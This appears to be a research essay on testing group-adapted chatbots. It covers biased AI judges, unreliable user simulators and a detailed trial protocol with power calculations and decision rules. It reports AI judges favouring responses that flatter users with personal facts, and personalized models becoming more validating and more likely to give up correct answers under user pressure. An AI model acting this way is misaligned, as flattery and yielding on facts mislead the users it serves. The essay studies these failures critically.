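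All five AI judges rated the same responses more favorably than the annotators did. One reason is that several open-weight judges gave higher scores to responses that mentioned a fact about the user, for example by opening with "Given your interest in machine learning". On the five-point scale, such mentions changed the annotators' ratings by only 0.03. They lowered GPT-5.4's ratings by only 0.07 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 0.39, so the size and direction of the bias depend on the judge.

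Models that mentioned users' traits more often in their own responses also rewarded such mentions more when judging. The correlation was 0.90, though with only five models. A developer who uses the same model to write and judge responses may therefore be measuring that model's habits. In a test of group-adaptive models, an opening like "As a retiree, you may prefer" could raise the score in every group without making the answer more useful.

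The best judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at about 0.37, while the annotators' own ratings had an average correlation of 0.325 with one another. These correlations are low partly because people disagree about what good personalization is. The annotators were also not the users whose facts the models had used. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the person a response is for should ideally judge it.

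### How the evaluator changes the result

In *UXBench Pro*, the results depended on the type of user as well as on whether the evaluator could see the user's profile. The benchmark classifies users by how they use the like and dislike buttons. Its evaluator preferred the personalized response in 61.3% of comparisons for critical users and 39.5% for silent ones. The figure over all users was 45.2%, which suggests that personalization does harm, but it rose to 49.9% when each type of user was weighted equally, which suggests no effect.

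These are predictions by a reward model, not choices by the users in each group. The profile given to the model states whether the user tends to be critical, so the differences may partly reflect how the model responds to the word "critical".

This reward model is better validated than most AI judges, because its developers first tested it on 800 real choices between two responses. With the profile, it matched the user's choice 81.9% of the time, close to the 82.7% for human annotators. Without the profile it scored 76.9%, and the best general-purpose model scored 65.3%. But the main results break down this accuracy by the reason one response was better, such as style, rather than by user group, so the model could be much less accurate for silent users than for critical ones.

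AI judges may be more reliable at describing responses than at predicting who will like them. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, used GPT-4o-mini to compare nine models' responses with and without a user profile. They distinguished affective alignment (emotional support and tone) from epistemic alignment (adopting the user's beliefs or giving way under pressure).

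When people asked for personal advice, the judge rated the personalized response more emotionally validating in 65.8% of comparisons and more hedged in 70.0%, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8%. Personalization had the opposite effect on independence in debates, where the judge rated the personalized response more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of comparisons. A single preference score would hide this difference, which matters when deciding whether to use an adapted model as an adviser or a debating partner.

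Kelley and Riedl drew the profiles at random, so their results show the effect of giving a model some profile, not the right one. In a check on one model, neutral, impersonal text had no effect, while demographics alone made the model more open to a user who disagreed with it in 83.5% of comparisons. This supports their view that personal information caused the change. They acknowledge that all their users were simulated and that real people may not separate warmth from agreement as clearly as the judge did.

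### What would make simulation reliable enough

Simulation is still useful for finding obviously broken versions of a model, and for tests that would be dangerous with real people, such as conversations about self-harm. The simulators are also improving, though unevenly. Kirk and colleagues describe theirs as relatively naive, and cite newer ones trained on real behavior or trained to stay in character. In *UXBench Pro*, showing simulators examples of real users' messages made the wording more realistic for 11 of 12 models, but made explicit feedback, such as likes and dislikes, more realistic for only 3 of 10.

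More simulated users cannot make up for a bad simulator. Let g₁ and g₂ be two groups' true gains, and b₁ and b₂ the amounts by which the simulator overstates them. Then

simulated difference = (g₁ − g₂) + (b₁ − b₂)

If both groups actually gain 2 points, but the simulator overstates the gain by 4 points for one group and 1 point for the other, the simulation will show a 3-point difference that does not exist. Simulating 100,000 users would make this difference highly statistically significant but would not correct it. The errors cancel only if they are equal, so an evaluator has to measure them separately in each group.

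Checking a simulator's error for each group takes real ratings from the group's members on the same models and prompts, and those ratings must not have been used to build or tune the simulator. The error also has to be small compared with the gain the developer wants to claim. If the difference between a person's real and simulated gain has a standard deviation of 25 points, estimating a group's average error to within 1 point takes about 2,400 real raters from that group. With that many raters, the developer could usually measure the gain directly.

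Validation therefore saves money only if the developer can reuse it for later models, but a new base model or simulator could change the errors. A developer could instead use a smaller human sample to correct the simulated average. If simulated and real scores have a correlation of r, this reduces the number of human raters needed by up to a fraction r². The best AI judge in Zhang and colleagues' study achieved a correlation of roughly 0.37, which would reduce the number of raters by up to about 14%. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce it by up to 64%, but the correlation would have to be that high within the group in question.

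## A protocol for testing a group-adaptive model

Suppose a company has trained a separate version of its chatbot for each of three groups: people aged 65 or over (20% of its adult users), people in rural areas (15%) and people who attend church at least once a month (10%). It wants to advertise that each version serves its group better. Nearly every part of the study design below has a precedent, but no study described so far includes all the parts.

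### Four models, compared blind

The study uses PRISM-X's layout of four blind trials, each with four models that participants talk to and then rate from 0 to 100.

| Model | Training data | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | None beyond the base model's | Kirk and colleagues |
| Pooled | 20,000 comparisons from all users | Kirk and colleagues |
| Own group's | 20,000 comparisons from the participant's group | Zhao and colleagues |
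| Another group's | 20,000 comparisons from one of the other two groups, chosen at random | Zhao and colleagues |

The most important comparison is between the own-group model and the pooled one, because the difference between them is the targeting gain. People who belong to none of the three groups have no model of their own, so they rate the generic model, the pooled model and two of the three adapted ones. Their ratings help show whether, for example, the churchgoers' model suits churchgoers in particular. People whose data trained any of the models may not take part, because Orlikowski and colleagues found that a model can learn about particular raters without learning anything about their group.

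As in PRISM-X, the models get new letters and random positions in every trial. A response can still reveal its origin with an opening like "As a retiree", so participants should guess which model the company made for their group after their last rating. These guesses need careful interpretation because, in 79.4% of PRISM-X trials, people's favorite first response was also the one that felt most personalized to them. Participants may have liked responses because they seemed personal, or assumed that a response they liked must be personal.

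PRISM-X showed that telling the models how much to write does not keep their responses equally long. The company should choose training comparisons in which the preferred responses are, on average, no longer than the rejected ones. It should then run a pilot to check that the average lengths of the models' first responses differ by less than 5%. The plan should also include a second analysis that adjusts for the length of the first response, because the participant's enjoyment of the conversation cannot yet have affected it.

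A pilot can also catch unexpected problems. Akbulut and colleagues ran one with 119 people and saw the chatbot escalating the emotional content of some conversations, so they changed the instructions for every version before starting their five-day trial.

The plan also needs one rule for failed responses, which made the targeting gain in PRISM-X so uncertain. The software retries a failed response before showing anything. If the response still fails, the analysis drops that trial for all four models.

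### Prompts as a sample

Participants write their own opening message in two of the four trials, which keeps the test realistic. In the other two, the software gives them a message from a bank of 1,000 written by other users, with equal numbers from each group. Groups might rate a model differently because they want different answers or because they ask different questions, and the shared messages help to separate these two reasons.

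The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends stating whether a result applies only to the questions in a test. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of accuracy on the population have larger confidence intervals, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. NIST demonstrated its methods on 22 models and three benchmarks with known answers, but the reasoning also applies to ratings.

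Suppose the gap between the own-group and pooled models varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 8 points. Using 1,000 shared prompts instead of 20 then cuts the resulting standard error from 1.8 points to 0.25. In this protocol, the error is only about half that 0.25 because half the trials use participants' own messages.

### Ratings and mistakes

The primary outcome is the 0–100 rating, because the company is selling a general chatbot and not a tutor or a companion.

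The protocol measures harm by having members of the three groups answer ten factual questions with help from their own group's model and ten with help from the pooled model. The software draws the questions at random from a large bank. The harm outcome is the number of wrong answers people give with their own group's model minus the number they give with the pooled model. It would rise if the group's model abandoned correct answers when users doubted them, or if people trusted that model too readily.

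Researchers have studied the two problems separately. Zhao and colleagues measured how often each group's adapters gave up correct answers, without users. Akbulut and colleagues measured trust by asking people to list plausible uses for a household item while a chatbot suggested some impossible ones. Neither personalized version of the chatbot led people to accept significantly more impossible suggestions than the control. People who had used the version with memory accepted about 0.5 more of the plausible suggestions on average, but this result was exploratory.

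Medicine offers little guidance on measuring harm by subgroup. Tanniou and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on methods for subgroup analysis and found none specifically about safety.

### Hypotheses and analysis

Before recruiting anyone, the company publishes its definitions of the groups, its analysis code and four predictions.

1. Members of each group rate their own group's model above the pooled model.
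2. This advantage is larger among members than among everyone else.
3. Members do not give more wrong answers with their own group's model.
4. The advantage is larger for people aged 65 or over than for the other two groups.

The fourth prediction is the riskiest, so it helps most with ICEMAN's question about direction. It has some basis, because Petrova and colleagues found that model rankings differed more by age than by political affiliation or ethnicity. But differences in rankings of existing models are only indirect evidence about who gains from adaptation.

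The analysis treats each rating as a sum:

rating = average for this group and model + person + person × model + prompt + prompt × model + trial + noise

The first term contains the group-by-model interaction. The others are random effects, so the analysis treats the people, prompts and trials as samples from larger populations. The "person" term accounts for some people rating more generously than others, and "person × model" accounts for some people gaining more than others from the same model. "Prompt × model" accounts for a model doing unusually well on certain messages, and should also vary by group. "Trial" accounts for a person rating all four conversations in a trial similarly. PRISM-X's analysis included only the "person" random effect.

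For each group, the company then calculates two numbers:

gain = own-group model − pooled model, among members

difference = gain − (the same two models' difference among everyone else)

Each set of three tests gets its own Holm correction. The tests for harm get no correction, because missing a real harm would be worse than investigating a false alarm. With three groups and two harm tests per group (one for lower ratings and one for more wrong answers), the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% if the tests are independent and the models make no difference.

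### How many people the study needs

For comparisons within the same person, the number of people needed for 80% power is

n = 7.84 × SD² / gain²

where SD is the standard deviation of people's differences between the two models, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². If the SD is 15 points and the gain is 1.5, n is 784.

Data from PRISM-X suggest that an SD of 15 is nearly right. Single ratings had a variance of 476 after accounting for differences between people, models and topics. The difference between two models, averaged over four trials, should therefore have a variance of 2 × 476/4 = 238, which gives an SD of 15.4. Working backward from the standard error of the targeting gain gives a similar SD of 0.676 × √530 = 15.56. If gains vary between people with an SD of about 10 points, the total SD is closer to 18.

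| What the study must detect | SD of 15 | SD of 15.56 | SD of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain of 1.5 points | 784 | 844 | 1,129 |
| Difference of 1.5 points between equal halves | 3,136 | 3,375 | 4,516 |
| Difference of 1.5 points between a 10% group and the rest | 8,711 | 9,374 | 12,544 |

In the last row, the company recruits at random. If it instead recruits churchgoers until they make up half the sample, the numbers fall by nearly two thirds, to those in the row above.

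The company should plan for an SD of 18. The strictest threshold in a Holm correction for three groups is 0.05/3, which raises the required sample from 1,129 to about 1,500 members per group. Adding 1,500 people from outside the three groups brings the total to 6,000. Members of the other groups also rate each adapted model, so each group can be compared with about 2,500 outsiders. The study can then detect a difference of about 2 points between members and everyone else, even at the strictest threshold. The difference could easily be that large, because a model trained for churchgoers may suit other people worse than the pooled model does.

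These formulas are approximate. It is better to simulate the whole study with the planned analysis, as Akbulut and colleagues did 5,000 times, including their correction for multiple tests. The target of 1.5 points may be optimistic, because it comes from a model fitted to individuals, and a group's average preferences probably describe each member less well. Detecting half that gain, 0.75 points, would take four times as many people.

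For the harm outcome, suppose the difference in wrong answers per ten questions varies from person to person with an SD of 2. With 1,500 members, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.1 answers either side of the estimate, and the study can detect an increase of about 0.15 wrong answers with 80% power. The pilot should check the assumed SD.

### Decision rules

The company applies these rules to each group in order and stops at the first one that fits.

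| Verdict | Rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Untestable claim | Before the study, the company finds that it cannot recruit enough members for 80% power to detect a gain of 1.5 points | It makes no claim about this group |
| Harm | The 95% interval for the gain is entirely below zero, or the interval for extra wrong answers is entirely above zero | The group gets the pooled model |
| Confirmed gain | The gain is significant after Holm's correction, and a second study finds it again | The company can advertise the gain |
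| No detectable gain | None of the above | The group gets the pooled model, and the company reports the interval |

The company must decide whether a claim is untestable before it sees any ratings. Otherwise, it could describe a disappointing result as a lack of data. Even if the study detects no gain, it can still rule out a gain of 1.5 points, the size it was designed to detect, if the upper end of the interval is below that.

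The next table shows invented results, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | Gain among members | Same comparison among everyone else | Extra wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) | 0.1 | 0.03 (−0.07 to 0.13) |
| Rural | 1.9 (1.0 to 2.8) | 1.8 | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) |
| Churchgoers | 0.3 (−0.6 to 1.2) | −1.2 | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) |

The older users show a gain that the company can try to confirm. The rural users do too, but everyone else likes the rural model almost as much, perhaps because its training data were cleaner. The company should consider offering that model to all its users, which would also remove the need to ask where they live.

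The churchgoers' model suits churchgoers 1.5 points better than it suits other people, a significant difference (p = 0.014). But churchgoers do not clearly prefer it to the pooled model, and they make more mistakes with it. If the company had only compared churchgoers with other people, it would have counted the model as a success.

### Repeating the study

A second study uses the same models and analysis but new people, prompts and factual questions. A different team should run it if possible.

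Tanniou and colleagues recommend planning a replication around the effect the first study was designed to detect, because the observed effect is likely to be an overestimate. Planning around the 2.3 points observed for older users would require only 480 members, but a study of that size would have about a 45% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.5 points. Raising that chance to 80% would require 1,129 members.

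Recruiting only older people might save the company money, but the trial could then confirm only that they benefit, not that they benefit more than others. The BiDil trial had this weakness, and so would the follow-up that Fingerhut and colleagues propose for their surgical patch, which would be limited to patients whose surgeons sew the pancreas closed by hand. To confirm both a gain of 1.5 points among older users and a 2-point difference between their gain and everyone else's, the company would need about 2,500 people, half of them aged 65 or over.

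### What reporting standards already ask for

Medical journals already expect much of this documentation. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that every report of a randomized trial should include. Researchers have to say where to find the registration, protocol and analysis plan, and how others can get the data and code. They also have to define their outcomes in advance, explain how they assessed harms and handled missing data, and disclose important changes made after the trial began.

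The CONSORT checklist seems to make trial reports more complete. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reports on 25 of 27 items. Careful journals may be more likely to endorse the checklist, so endorsement may not have caused the difference. CONSORT also includes an item for describing the comparison treatment, but it gives no guidance on which one to choose. A company could therefore satisfy that item while comparing its adapted model only with the generic one.

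Standards for AI research are newer. In 2026, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, a consensus checklist meant to make studies that use language models more transparent and reproducible. In nonbinding guidance on the statistics of benchmarks, NIST asks evaluators to state their assumptions. None of these documents requires a company to run a trial before advertising an adapted model.

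### Cost and cheaper versions

At PRISM-X's cost per person, 6,000 participants would cost £62,400. Giving the 4,500 group members ten more minutes for the factual questions would add £9,000. Finding 1,500 churchgoers means screening about 15,000 people, which would add £3,000 at a minute each. The total is about £75,000 before recruitment fees, staff and computing. A large AI company can easily afford this, but a university team or a small developer may not be able to.

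A smaller developer can work in stages and stop as soon as a result looks hopeless.

1. It tests the models on survey answers it has held back, as Zhao and colleagues did, and measures how often each one gives up correct answers. This requires no participants. If a group's own model matches the group no better than another group's model does, there is little reason to continue.
2. It runs a pilot with about 100 people to check response lengths, technical failures and the spread of ratings.
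3. It recruits 1,129 members across the three groups, for about £12,000, and tests whether they prefer their own group's model to the pooled one on average.
4. It runs the full study with new people.

Stopping early in this way cannot create false positives, because only the last stage can support a claim, but it can miss real gains. If one of three equally represented groups gains 1.5 points and the other two gain nothing, the average gain in the third stage is 0.5 points, and the developer will probably stop. A developer who expects only one group to benefit should test that group alone.

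Dropping the generic model and the other group's model would also save money, perhaps halving the time each person spends. The developer could still estimate the targeting gain, but would learn less about why members prefer a model and would not find out whether the adapted model is better than no fine-tuning.

### Asking people which group they belong to

Some people reasonably don't want to tell an AI company their religion, and those who refuse may differ from those who answer. In PRISM-X, only 18 of the 530 participants declined to give their religion, and 21 declined to give their ethnicity. But the participants had already agreed to two long studies, so ordinary users could refuse much more often.

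A recruitment firm can keep the participants' identities and give the company only a code for each person's group. Akbulut and colleagues let people skip any question in their intake survey. After explaining the study, they offered to delete participants' data permanently, and one person asked them to do so. Someone who won't state their religion can still take part in the comparisons for age and rural residence.

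Testing by stated membership can also overstate the benefit, however well privacy is protected, because a finished product that infers who goes to church from what people type will sometimes be wrong. Suppose churchgoers gain 1.5 points from their model and other people lose 1.2 from it. If a fifth of the people who get the model are not churchgoers, the average gain falls to about 1 point. The company therefore has to test both the model that matches each person's own description and the model its system would actually give them.

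### Models that change before the results arrive

The company may replace the model before testing is finished, which is a serious problem for trials that follow people for months. The main study here needs only one session from each participant, so it could plausibly finish within a few weeks, even with the time it takes to recruit enough churchgoers.

The company also keeps its training data and method when it changes the base model. It can train new versions, recruit about 1,100 members of a group for which it has already confirmed a gain, and check whether the gain remains. The earlier study counts as prior evidence, and a multilevel model can combine results from successive versions. Until the company has run this check, its advertising should name the version it tested. If it replaces its models too often to run even this check, it has no good basis for claiming that the current version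 helps any particular group.

### People who belong to several groups

Many older people in rural areas go to church, so some participants will belong to more than one group. A participant who belongs to two groups should rate both groups' models and count as a member of each, which also makes recruitment cheaper. A participant who belongs to all three can rate the three adapted models and the pooled model, and skip the generic one.

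The company also has to decide which model people in more than one group will get in practice, and publish the rule before the study. It might let them choose, or give them all the pooled model. It should report results for the overlapping groups separately, because the older users' model could help older people on average and still harm those who are also churchgoers.

With 100 people who belong to all three groups, the study could reliably detect only gains or losses of about 5 points or more. It could therefore find a large harm, but it could not certify that these people benefit. Adding more groups would create more small overlaps, and the limits on testing every combination would soon apply. The practical answer is to adapt to few groups, make claims only about the groups tested and let anyone switch to the pooled model.
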